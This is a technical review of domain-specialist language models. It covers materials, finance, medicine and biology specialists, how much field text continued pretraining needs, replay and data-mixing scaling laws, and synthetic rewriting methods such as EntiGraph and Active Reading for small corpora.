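where Δ is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most tempting wrong one. Subtracting the result for a copy with its words in random order removes any benefit that comes from vocabulary alone. The team sampled each group b in proportion to

(natural share of b) × exp(3z_b)

where z_b is the group's average value, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A group one standard deviation above the mean therefore appeared about 20 times as often, relative to its natural share, as an average group.

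Supervised fine-tuning then used 133,000 examples. Only about 23,000 of them concerned materials, and most of the others taught general skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. A language model wrote many of the materials questions from papers, with a true-or-false judgement and supporting evidence for every answer option.

The final stage was self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. A frozen copy read each problem together with evidence from the literature. The model in training saw only the problem and learned to give the same probabilities as the frozen copy, by minimising

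KL(q_with evidence ‖ p_without evidence)

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they match. This stage tries to get the model to answer from memory what it can answer with the source text in front of it. Chen and colleagues added three small modules for this stage. They trained one on evidence about atoms and defects, one on evidence about grains and fibres, and one on evidence about whole parts. They also trained a further component to combine the three.

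#### What the ablations found

An ablation removes or changes one part of a recipe to see how much it matters. Chen and colleagues ran theirs on a much smaller related model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The scores below are percentages, and each of the last three rows shows the result of a separate change to the first row's recipe.

| Training of the small model | FrontierMat | New questions written by a language model |
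|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining and fine-tuning | 18.0 | 35.9 |
| The same, with the most useful papers favoured | 18.3 | 39.4 |
| The same as the first row, plus distillation into one module | 20.1 | 59.0 |
| The same as the first row, plus distillation into modules for each scale | 20.5 | 59.4 |

Favouring the useful papers made no measurable difference on FrontierMat. Separate modules for each scale were no better than a single module, within the margin of error. Distillation helped, but added only 2.5 points on FrontierMat, compared with more than 23 on questions that a language model had written in the same way as the training questions. The two tests use different scoring rules, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the small model seems to have learned a good deal about one style of question that it could not use on the harder test.

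The 2.5 points are only part of the benefit of specialisation, because the small model in the first row had already gone through continued pretraining and fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues don't report its score before that. These small-scale tests also used a 35-billion-parameter model as the teacher instead of a copy of the student. The ablations therefore leave most of the large model's 18.7-point gain unexplained.

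#### Knowledge or caution?

The scoring rule may help explain the gain. In 232 of the 330 problems, more than one option is correct. A model gets full credit for the exact set, half credit for an incomplete set with no mistakes, and no credit if it includes any wrong option. On these multiple-answer problems, the Qwen model rose from 16.1% to 38.3%, which accounts for more than 15 points of the 18.7-point overall gain.

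Four of the five general-purpose models that the team analysed often lost credit by choosing too many options. Each chose all the correct options plus at least one wrong one on 35–49% of these problems, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra, the fifth model, and 5% for the specialist. The specialist may know better which results occurred. But it may also have learned to leave out doubtful options, which the half credit rewards, and its fine-tuning included practice in judging each option separately. Explaining the scoring rule in the general-purpose models' prompt might therefore close some of the gap.

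The specialist also improved on tests by other groups, so caution can't be the whole explanation. It gained 14.0 points over its starting model on MatSciBench, which draws on university textbooks, and 8.6 on MSQA, which uses yes-or-no style questions. On a third test, MaScQA, both models scored about 95%. The specialist's average over six general tests rose from 79.0% to 79.8%, although its score on the broad knowledge test MMLU fell by 2.3 points.

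It is much less certain that the specialist matches GPT-6 Astra across materials science. The same team built the test and the model, and some of its members work for a materials company, Shanghai Mataria Technology. The probe questions used to decide which papers to favour covered the same mix of topics as FrontierMat. Nearly four fifths of the materials text came from a collection on composites, and the rest came from one on two-dimensional materials such as graphene. Composites are over-represented in the test as well. The result could be quite different for semiconductors or battery materials.

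Chen and colleagues kept the test problems and answers out of the training data. They also held back papers from 2026 onwards and a random 1% of earlier papers, but they don't describe removing the older studies behind the test problems. The specialist may therefore have been trained on some of those studies. The general-purpose models may have been too, but the studies probably made up a much smaller share of their training data. This exposure is a legitimate advantage for a scientist who wants an assistant that has absorbed the literature, but it makes the test a weaker guide to how well the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments.

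### How long does a lead last?

A specialist model's lead over the best general-purpose model can be short. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model for finance with 50 billion parameters, which Bloomberg trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. It beat general-purpose models of similar size on financial tasks. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before the paper appeared, and BloombergGPT was behind general-purpose models on some tasks almost from the start.

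Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required multi-step calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76% and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial documents. Bloomberg trained its model from scratch, so there is no base model to compare it with, and we can't tell from these scores how much the financial text contributed.

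Google's Med-PaLM models held their lead in medicine for somewhat longer. The first, from December 2022, scored 67.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in May 2023, though Google credited a stronger starting model and better prompting as well as medical fine-tuning. In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that GPT-4 scored 90.2% with no medical training beyond what OpenAI had given it.

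They did this entirely through the prompt. For each exam question, software found similar practice questions and added them to the prompt, along with solutions GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 then answered several times with the options in a different order, and its most frequent answer was taken as final. This uses far more computing than answering each question once, but Med-PaLM 2 had also combined many attempts.

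General-purpose models overtook both specialists, and later overtook AstroSage too. A developer can avoid this by repeating the specialist training on each new general-purpose model, which is easiest for a company that makes both kinds of model.

### What the laboratories offer scientists

OpenAI seems to be doing this with GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that it launched in April. Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it specifically on common biology workflows. A June update built on GPT-5.5. In October, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety document for a further version whose name suggests a link to GPT-6.

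The June update allows a fairly close comparison between a specialist and the general-purpose model of the same generation. The first three rows come from OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, and the last from its *Introducing LifeSciBench*.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 25.1% | 27.5% |
| GeneBench (long analyses of genomic data) | 20.4% | 21.6% |
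| LabWorkBench (help with laboratory protocols) | 55.8% | 63.2% |
| LifeSciBench (research tasks, share passed) | 25.7% | 36.1% |

GPT-Rosalind is ahead on all four tests, but the first two differences are small, and the June announcement gives neither the number of questions nor a margin of error. The gains on laboratory protocols and research tasks are larger. A model passes a LifeSciBench task if it earns at least 70% of the points in a marking scheme, so a modest improvement in many answers can turn quite a few of them into passes. OpenAI designed all four tests and says it uses LifeSciBench to guide the model's development, so independent results are more important here.

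OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, advertises a much larger figure for GeneBench, a 53.7% increase in "performance per token". In the June results, accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, but GPT-Rosalind used 31% fewer tokens. Dividing the ratio of new to old accuracy by the same ratio for tokens gives almost exactly the advertised figure. Most of the increase therefore comes from shorter answers, which save money but don't make the analysis correct more often.

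OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the first version of GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, an outside test that covers tasks such as finding literature and designing protocols. The largest improvement was in designing the DNA and enzymes needed to clone a gene. The specialist may have useful strengths, but this result hardly makes it a replacement for the general-purpose model. OpenAI also released a plugin that connects both GPT-Rosalind and its general-purpose models to more than 50 databases and tools, so only part of what it offers biologists depends on the specialist.

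Anthropic's main science product, Claude Science, is built around a general-purpose agent rather than a specialist language model. In the app, which came out in June, the agent plans the work and calls on more than 60 ready-made skills and connections to scientific resources. Scientific Computing World's *Anthropic launches Claude Science AI workbench for researchers* describes the app as built on the existing Claude models.

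The app's field-specific training is in predictors separate from the Claude model. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) lists Evo 2, which models DNA sequences, and Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict molecular structures. Google's Science Skills also use separate predictors. Anthropic's evidence for the app consists mainly of users' experiences. For instance, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said that it cut the time for a genetic analysis of brain tumours to about a tenth, and his group checked the results independently. Such reports can't show how much of the benefit came from the Claude model and how much from the tools.

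General-purpose models have also started to do some of the predictors' work. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models had designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. OpenAI's general-purpose models are moving into the same field as the specialist biology model it sells.

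## How much text does training on a field's literature need?

Developers have continued pretraining language models on from about one billion to more than twenty billion tokens of a field's text, and Bloomberg trained a model from scratch on hundreds of billions. In the few studies that tested models at several points during training, most of the measurable gain came within the first few billion tokens.

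The table below lists some of these corpora, and its figures include only text from the field. *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad, 2023) describes FinPythia, a finance model. The figure for ChipNeMo, a model for chip designers, comes from *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (Faroz, 2025).

| Model | Field | Field text (billions of tokens) | Starting model |
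|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGPT | Neuroscience | 1.3 | Mistral-7B |
| AstroSage 8B | Astronomy | 3.3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| FrontierMat's specialist | Materials science | about 8.6 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| Eight German medical models | Medicine | 9.5 | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 0.5B to 8B |
| Prospero | Fusion and other science | about 17 | Nemotron 49B |
| ChipNeMo | Chip design | 23.1 | Models with 7B, 13B and 70B |
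| FinPythia | Finance | 23.9 | Pythia 1B and 6.9B |
| BloombergGPT | Finance | 363 | None |

These sizes mostly reflect how much text the developers could collect and afford to process. A developer who trains once on a whole corpus and then tests the result can't tell whether half of it would have been enough. Training on the full corpus raised the larger FinPythia model's average score on four financial tasks from 50.6 to 54.8, but Xie and colleagues got better results from a selected 10% of the text. AstroSage 70B may have had too little training, since its loss was still falling when the computing budget ran out.

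### Eight models and 18 checkpoints

The most direct evidence comes from *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), published in November by researchers at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They trained eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, in a single pass over the German medical web pages from their April study, which come to 9.5 billion tokens. They saved 18 checkpoints (copies of the weights) for each model, more often early in training, and merged each checkpoint with its starting model before testing it.

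The team measured medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions. For open-ended answers, it gave each checkpoint and its starting model the same 216 medical prompts and had GPT-5 mini pick the better answer. To measure how much the wording had changed without relying on a judge, it also compared how often each token appeared in the two models' answers.

For every model and measure, the team then fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and levels off:

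y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of training tokens, y₀ is the score at the start, A is the level the curve approaches, and τ sets how fast it gets there. The model has made 90% of its total gain when e^(−x/τ) falls to 0.1, at x = τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ. For example, if a model reaches 90% after 3.5 billion tokens, τ is about 1.5 billion. On the fitted curve, that model makes half its gain in the first billion tokens and 99% of it in the first 7 billion.

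| Measure | Median tokens for 90% of the gain | Models with a clear curve |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the model's answers | 1.7 billion | 8 of 8 |
| Change in wording | 1.9 billion | 5 of 8 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 3.5 billion | 6 of 8 |

So the models needed about 3.5 billion tokens, roughly the size of AstroSage's corpus of about 250,000 papers and other text, to learn most of the facts they were going to learn from this text. The estimates for individual models are rough. For Qwen3 0.6B, the estimate is 6.3 billion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.8 to 13.7 billion. The median also leaves out two models whose accuracy changed too little or too erratically to fit a curve, so it applies only to models that clearly learned something.

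The figure also depends on the training schedule. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers it over the whole run, so the models' scores may have levelled off partly because the weight updates were getting smaller. On the other hand, the checkpoint at 3.5 billion tokens came from the middle of a longer run, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end there would probably have produced a somewhat better model, because the loss tends to fall fastest while the learning rate is coming down.

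#### Sounding expert before knowing more

Preference scores levelled off earlier than accuracy in five of the six models with clear curves for both. The median difference was 1.5 billion tokens. If the two measures levelled off at the same speed, chance alone would produce a difference at least this consistent about 6% of the time (p = 0.06). That narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, and six models are too few to be conclusive. Doll and colleagues therefore call the difference a consistent tendency and don't claim to know its exact size.

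Other results support the tendency. GPT-5 mini also rated the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement peaked early, while factuality kept rising until the end of training, most visibly in the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. On HealthBench, which grades health conversations against criteria written by doctors, only two of the eight models scored higher at the end of training than at the start. These two also had the clearest gains in multiple-choice accuracy.

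A model can therefore learn to sound like a medical expert before it learns much more medicine. A developer who relies on a language model to grade the answers might stop training at about two billion tokens, when the answers have the right tone but the model's knowledge is still improving.

#### Language and field together

A model trained on German medical pages learns both German and medicine, and the study included no models trained on non-medical German text for comparison. Learning German probably accounts for some of the gains. All four Qwen3 models improved by 1 to 4 points on a German version of HellaSwag, which tests how well a model can continue everyday descriptions. The amount of text needed could be quite different for a model that already reads English well and is trained on an English-language astronomy corpus.

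### Predicting the result before training

Saving checkpoints tells a developer how a run went. A scaling law, which is a formula fitted to many smaller runs, predicts how a run will go. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, fitted one for continued pretraining that includes the mix of field text and general text. They trained Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters in six fields, including chemistry, law and medicine, on up to 26 billion tokens and in nine different mixes. Their law is

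L(N, D, r) = E + A/N^α + B·r^η/D^β + C/r′^γ, where r′ = r + ε

L is the loss on text that the model has not trained on. N is the number of parameters, and D is the total number of training tokens, counting field and general text together. The share r is the fraction of those tokens that come from the kind of text on which L is measured. To predict the loss on chemistry papers, r is the share of chemistry text. To predict the loss on general text, the team fits the formula again with r as the share of general text. The remaining symbols are constants estimated from the runs:

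- E is the part of the loss that remains however large the model and the corpus become.
- A/N^α is the part that shrinks as the model gets larger, and α sets how quickly.
- B·r^η/D^β is the part that shrinks with more training text, at a speed set by β. The factor r^η makes each additional token more useful when more of the training text is relevant.
- C/r′^γ is the penalty for having too little relevant text in the mix. It falls as r rises, at a speed set by γ. The small constant ε, usually near 0.1, keeps it from becoming infinite when r is zero.

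The factor r^η on its own would make the loss rise with the share of relevant text, so the team constrained the constants so that the last term always falls by more than the third term rises.

#### Choosing the share of field text

Suppose a developer wants to train the 1.8B model on 10 billion tokens and make it as good as possible at chemistry without raising its general loss by more than 3%. The general loss is 2.8602 before training, so the limit is 2.8602 × 1.03 = 2.9460. A larger share of chemistry text lowers the chemistry loss and raises the general loss, so the best mix is the one that raises the general loss exactly to the limit.

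The law puts this at 92.4% chemistry, or 9.24 billion tokens of chemistry and 0.76 billion of general text. It predicts a general loss of 2.9458 and a chemistry loss of 1.7284. Que and colleagues trained the model on this mix and measured 2.9445 and 1.7291. The 3% limit is less strict than it may seem, because a 3% rise in general loss is a 9% rise in perplexity, from 17.5 to 19.0.

The best share is different when field text is scarce. With 5 billion tokens of music data and unlimited general text, the law puts the best share at 73.2% music, or 1.8 billion tokens of added general text. That mix gave the lowest music loss of the ten the team tried. But the losses ranged only from 0.731 to 0.750 and did not change smoothly across mixes, so the exact optimum matters little here.

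The law predicts only loss, and the Fraunhofer results suggest that a model can match a field's style well before it learns the facts. The law also fails when the share of general text is very small. In the law experiments, when that share was 5% or less, the loss on general text rose with more training, but the formula only allows it to fall. In all six fields, this reversal occurred somewhere below 10%. The chemistry example, with 7.6% general text, is therefore close to the range where the law is unreliable, although the prediction was accurate in that case.

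Fitting the law also takes a lot of compute. The main experiments used about 150,000 GPU-hours, ten times as many as the continued pretraining of AstroSage 8B. For new fields, Que and colleagues offer a version that estimates how learnable a field is from the loss early in training and how fast that loss falls. They estimate that it needs about 1% of the usual compute, but its predictions are less accurate.

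#### How long the starting model trained

The D-CPT Law doesn't include how much text the starting model saw during its original pretraining. Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, added this as P, the number of pretraining tokens per parameter. Their most accurate version for the new text is

L = E + A/N^α + B·r^ν/D^β′ + C/(r + ε)^γ + F/P^η, where β′ = β(1 − λP^ζ/(1 + P^ζ))

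In this law, r is the share of replay, even when L is the loss on the new text. The term F/P^η means that a longer-trained starting model can reach a lower loss. The adjusted exponent β′ lets the original pretraining also change how quickly further text lowers the loss.

The team tested the law on models pretrained in English and Arabic and then trained on French. They fitted the constants using models trained on 15 or 31 tokens per parameter, then predicted the French loss of models trained on 279. The average error was 0.7%, compared with 3.4% for the D-CPT Law.

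Goffinet and colleagues used their formulas to plan the training of an 8.1-billion-parameter model. They allowed its loss on the original languages to rise by at most 2% and required a French loss of 1.8 or less. The plan that needed the least training used 8.9 tokens per parameter with 34% replay, or about 72 billion tokens, roughly 48 billion of them French. These figures come from a calculation, not a training run, and a scientific field in a language the model already knows should need much less text. But the example shows how much the answer depends on the developer's target.

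### How little replay is enough?

General text added as replay uses computing time that could go to the field, so developers want as little of it as they can get away with. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, concluded that 1% is enough. They based this on 1,500 training runs with small models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. Their law for the loss on general text after training is

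L_general = L⁰_general + A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

L⁰_general is the general loss before training, D is the number of tokens of field text, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of replay. The other symbols are constants fitted for each field. Forgetting increases with the amount of field text and decreases with model size. Replay acts like a larger model. For arXiv papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so 1% replay has the same effect on the middle term as making the model 6.4 times larger, which cuts that term to about a quarter.

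Replay helps small models most. With 30 million tokens of arXiv text, the formula predicts that the 41-million-parameter model's general loss will rise by about 0.68 without replay and 0.22 with 1% replay. For the 1.27-billion-parameter model, the rise is about 0.11 without replay and 0.07 with it. Most of the larger model's remaining rise is the constant E, which replay doesn't remove. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to restarting training at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with.

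However, they used at most 30 million tokens of field text, about a hundredth of AstroSage's corpus. In their law, ten times as much arXiv text roughly doubles the middle term, but nobody has shown that the law holds for billions of tokens. Experiments by Que and colleagues suggest that 1% general text would be too little at that scale, since general loss kept rising when general text made up 5% or less. In *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025), 5–10% was enough to preserve general knowledge, though only for one 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on one kind of reasoning task. For a corpus of several billion tokens, 5–20% seems a reasonable range to test first, and FrontierMat's developers used 20%.

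*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that raising the share of replayed general text from 0% to 50% in medical training steadily reduced forgetting, but also steadily reduced how well the model adapted to medicine. The run with 50% replay had the lowest training loss, 1.47, compared with 2.10 for the run without replay, because familiar general text is easier to predict. A low loss on mixed training text is therefore a poor measure of progress in the field.

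Some replay can even help a model learn the field. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained small models on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, holding the total amount of training constant. With the best share of replay, the models reached a loss on the target text that would have required up to 1.87 times as much target text without replay. Replay helped most when the starting model had seen little of the target text. In a more realistic test, Kotha and Liang trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, and replay raised its accuracy on Basque questions by 2%.

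Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data, so Kotha and Liang used a public collection that resembles it. Most developers who start from an open-weight model have to do the same. *Replay on Demand* (2026) tests a method that adjusts replay during training, using both the original pretraining text and a substitute.

Merging can partly replace replay. After German medical training, Qwen3 4B's score on a German version of a school mathematics test fell from 71.2% to 57.9%, and merging the trained model with its starting model raised the score to 72.2%. Replay alone may not be enough. In the ADEPT experiments, it recovered little of the lost general knowledge.

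### Larger models need more computing, but perhaps not more text

Doll and colleagues found that models of all sizes improved over a similar number of tokens, so a model with ten times as many parameters did not need ten times as much text. Larger models did need more computing per token. Training Qwen2.5 0.5B on the full corpus took about 29 GPU-hours, and training the 7B version took about 250. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gain in preference score per unit of computing fell from 63 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest.

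Training still helped the larger model more when each was compared with the next size up. The preference score of Qwen2.5 7B against the unadapted 14B model rose from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 means the two are level. The 3B model's score against the 7B rose only from 0.07 to 0.16. Part of these gains again comes from training in German, which the larger models in each comparison had not received in the same way.

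Que and colleagues compared model sizes at a fixed amount of computing, with a mix of half legal and half general text:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss on legal text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.6 billion | 1.492 |
| 1.8 billion | 4.6 billion | 1.421 |
| 4 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.355 |
| 14 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.307 |

The largest model did best, although it was trained on the least text. It was probably already better at legal text before the extra training began, so this isn't evidence that it learned more from each token. But the result is a good reason for a group with a fixed budget and a modest corpus to start from the largest model it can afford to run.

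Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, expects larger models to need more text, and projects that models with 32 to 70 billion parameters will need several billion tokens. That projection extrapolates from only two models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The Fraunhofer study covers more sizes but stops at 8 billion parameters, so how much text larger models need is still an open question.

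### Better text can replace more text

Xie and colleagues chose their 10% of the financial corpus in different ways, favoring documents that resembled the test tasks, documents with high perplexity, which the model presumably knew less about, or documents with a varied mix of word types. To save computing, they calculated perplexity with a 70-million-parameter model, whose scores had a 0.97 correlation with those of a 1-billion-parameter model.

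Choosing text that resembles the test tasks is likely to improve scores on those tasks, but it may produce a narrower model, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Garbled text also has high perplexity, so a developer who uses perplexity to find unfamiliar text has to clean the corpus first.

Later work reports similar savings. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection*, a model trained on 1 billion tokens of selected medical text adapted better than one trained on 10 billion tokens with ordinary replay. Faroz describes a mathematics model, Rho-1, whose training skips or downweights uninformative tokens within a 15-billion-token corpus. This method raised accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 30% compared with ordinary training on the same data.

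But selection doesn't always help. When FrontierMat's developers favoured the papers that scored highest on their measure of usefulness, a small model did no better on their main test. The case for removing garbled, duplicate and off-topic text is stronger than for any particular way of ranking the rest.

### What the starting model already knows

A model has less to gain from text like that in its original training data. Bethune and colleagues also fitted a law for the loss on the field's own text, L_field = A/(N^α·D^β) + E. In this law, ten times as much text multiplies the part of the loss that training can reduce by 10^(−β). The exponent β varied widely:

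| Field text | β | Cut in the reducible loss from ten times as much text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.19 | 35% |
| arXiv papers | 0.10 | 21% |
| Full biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 0.05 | 11% |
| Biomedical abstracts (PubMed) | 0.01 | 2% |

Adding mathematics text probably helped so much because it is very different from the web pages the team used for pretraining. Biomedical abstracts are common on the web, and a tenfold increase in them barely helped. The models were small and the corpora tiny, so the exact percentages won't carry over to an 8-billion-parameter model, but the differences between fields probably will.

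The same pattern appears between generations of models. In the Fraunhofer study, the newer Qwen3 models gained less than the Qwen2.5 models from the same text, and after training, Qwen3 8B scored slightly lower on preference than its starting model. A specialist corpus worth training on in 2024 may therefore add little to a model released in 2026.

Before training, a developer can estimate what the starting model doesn't yet know about a field by measuring its perplexity on the field's text. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law*. They found that the benefit of simply adding more text fades quickly, and used their estimates to choose which text to train on.

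Regular, repetitive text also takes less training. Ponnock trained two Llama 3.2 models on 400 million tokens of reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of the fall in loss came within the first 200–250 million tokens, less than a tenth of the amount needed for German medicine. These reports use much the same headings and phrases every year, so a model can improve its predictions by learning the conventions. Ponnock measured only loss, so it's unclear whether the models could answer more questions about the companies.

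### Reading the same text again

A small field can't supply billions of tokens, and the simplest remedy is to train on the same papers more than once. Each repeat is worth less than the one before. One common way to model this, which Bethune and colleagues describe, discounts repeated text with the factor

1 − e^(−R/R*)

where R is the number of repeats and R* is a fitted constant. When R equals R*, the repeats have delivered 63% of all they can ever add, and at three times R* they have delivered 95%.

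This formula levels off, but in real training, too many passes can make a model memorise the exact wording of its training text, and its loss on unseen text from the same field then rises. Kotha and Liang saw this in their experiments and point out that the formula can't represent it. New text, where available, is therefore better than repeated text. In *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay*, unique examples consistently worked better than further passes over old ones.

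The number of safe passes depends on the size of the corpus and the model. AstroSage 70B showed no sign of memorisation after 2.5 passes over billions of tokens. Bethune and colleagues worked with between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and all their models eventually overfitted. Developers can find the limit by holding back some of the field's text, measuring the loss on it regularly and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss. That point comes quickly with a small corpus. A 334-million-parameter model reached it on 3 million tokens in less than half an hour on four GPUs.

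## What works when a field has only a few hundred documents?

A few hundred papers contain only a few million tokens, about a thousandth of what the German medical models needed, and a model overfits quickly on so little text. The best remedy so far is to have a language model restate the documents in many different ways and train on the results. Models trained this way on stories and encyclopedia passages have answered questions from memory about as well as models given the relevant passages. None of the studies in this section tested research papers.

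### Why a single statement of a fact isn't enough

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, in six sentences. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the training data.

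With one biography per person, a model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. More repetition didn't help. A model with 682 million parameters failed in the same way after seeing each biography 1,350 times. Variety made the difference:

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
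| Five, with the same sentences in shuffled order | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the internal state of a language model trained on biographies, testing it at different points in the text. When the model had seen only one biography per person, the classifier could name the person's employer about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared, when it was almost always right. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences, which are missing from a question that gives only the person's name. After the model was trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier could identify the employer from the name alone.

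A paper on a new alloy might give the composition, the heat treatment and the strength only once each, in that order. A model trained on it could learn to continue the paper word for word and still fail when someone asks how strong the alloy is.

This should be less of a problem for a general-purpose model, because its training data already includes many facts in many forms. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, the model also got better at answering questions about the others. But later experiments with Llama 3 showed that the problem doesn't disappear.

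The order in which training text states a fact also matters. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether models could identify a person from facts such as the birth date and birthplace. Accuracy was close to zero, whatever the model's size or training method, unless the training text also stated the facts in reverse order. A model trained on "compound X has a band gap of 1.4 eV" may therefore be unable to identify the compound from its band gap, which is a kind of search scientists often need.

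Five hundred papers take up roughly 30 megabytes as plain text, a small fraction of what a model with 8 billion parameters can hold, but getting the model to learn their contents is difficult. The capacity measurements in a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series (2024) relied on showing the model each fact 1,000 times.

### EntiGraph

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, produced the variety automatically with a method called EntiGraph. It has two steps:

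1. A language model reads a document and lists its entities, meaning the people, places, objects and concepts that matter in it.
2. The language model receives the document again with two or three of these entities, and writes a text about how they are related in that document. It repeats this for many pairs and triples.

For a paper on laser fusion, the entities might include "two-plasmon decay", "hot electrons" and "plasma density". One generated text would explain how two-plasmon decay produces hot electrons, and another would start from the plasma density at which the decay occurs. A document with n entities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 30 entities give 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

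The team tested the method on QuALITY, a set of 265 articles and short books, many of them science fiction, with 4,609 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 Turbo turned the 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million synthetic tokens. The team then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the synthetic text for two passes, mixing in some general text as replay. The model had to answer the questions without access to the source texts.

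| Llama 3 8B | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No further training, closed-book | 39.5% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text, closed-book | 56.2% |
| No further training, with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text, with retrieval | 62.6% |

Training raised accuracy by 16.7 points, which is 80% of the 20.9-point gain from retrieval. Retrieval was a strong baseline because it found the right story for more than 99% of the questions. Still, the trained model answered only 56% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

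In the same experiment, training Llama 3 8B on the 1.3 million source tokens alone made it perform worse. Training on simple paraphrases helped a little, but the benefit grew so slowly that the team stopped at 38 million tokens. Accuracy with EntiGraph kept rising roughly log-linearly, so each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same number of points.

#### Why rewriting can help at all

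EntiGraph adds no new facts, so it may seem odd that it helps. Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple mathematical model that treats knowledge as a network of links between entities. Suppose one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C. A model that only memorises what it reads learns these two links, but not the link between A and C. EntiGraph eventually asks for a text about A and C, and the generating model works out the connection from the document. After t generated texts, the share of links the trained model knows is roughly

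p + C(1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links that the source states directly, and C is the share that follows from chains of stated links. These indirect links fall into groups. Group k makes up a fraction μ(k) of them, and each new text has a probability aₖ of supplying a given link in that group. Links that lie on many chains appear early, and remote ones take much longer, so the curve rises quickly, then more slowly, and then levels off.

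The curve fits the measured accuracies well. It implies that no amount of generated text can teach the trained model a link that doesn't follow from the documents, unless the generator adds knowledge of its own.

Because of that exception, Llama may simply have absorbed what GPT-4 already knew. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the stories, less than the trained Llama model. In the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) also repeated the experiment with text generated by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the one being trained. Accuracy was lower at every amount of text than with GPT-4 as the generator, but it rose at the same rate. With 334 million synthetic tokens, the trained model again passed GPT-4's 51.3%.

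### Letting the model choose how to study

Active Reading, a method from Meta, gives the language model that generates the text more choice in how to rewrite each document. The model first proposes ways to study the document, such as paraphrasing it, drawing an analogy or linking it to other knowledge, and then rewrites it in each of those ways. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2026) used the method to train 8-billion-parameter models on the source documents of two tests.

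On questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, the trained model scored 66%, about four times the score of a model fine-tuned on the plain documents. This matched the starting model with the right document in its prompt. On FinanceBench, which asks about companies' financial reports, the trained model scored only 26%, still more than twice the result of plain fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also trained a model on a trillion generated tokens about Wikipedia, and it answered factual questions better than models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

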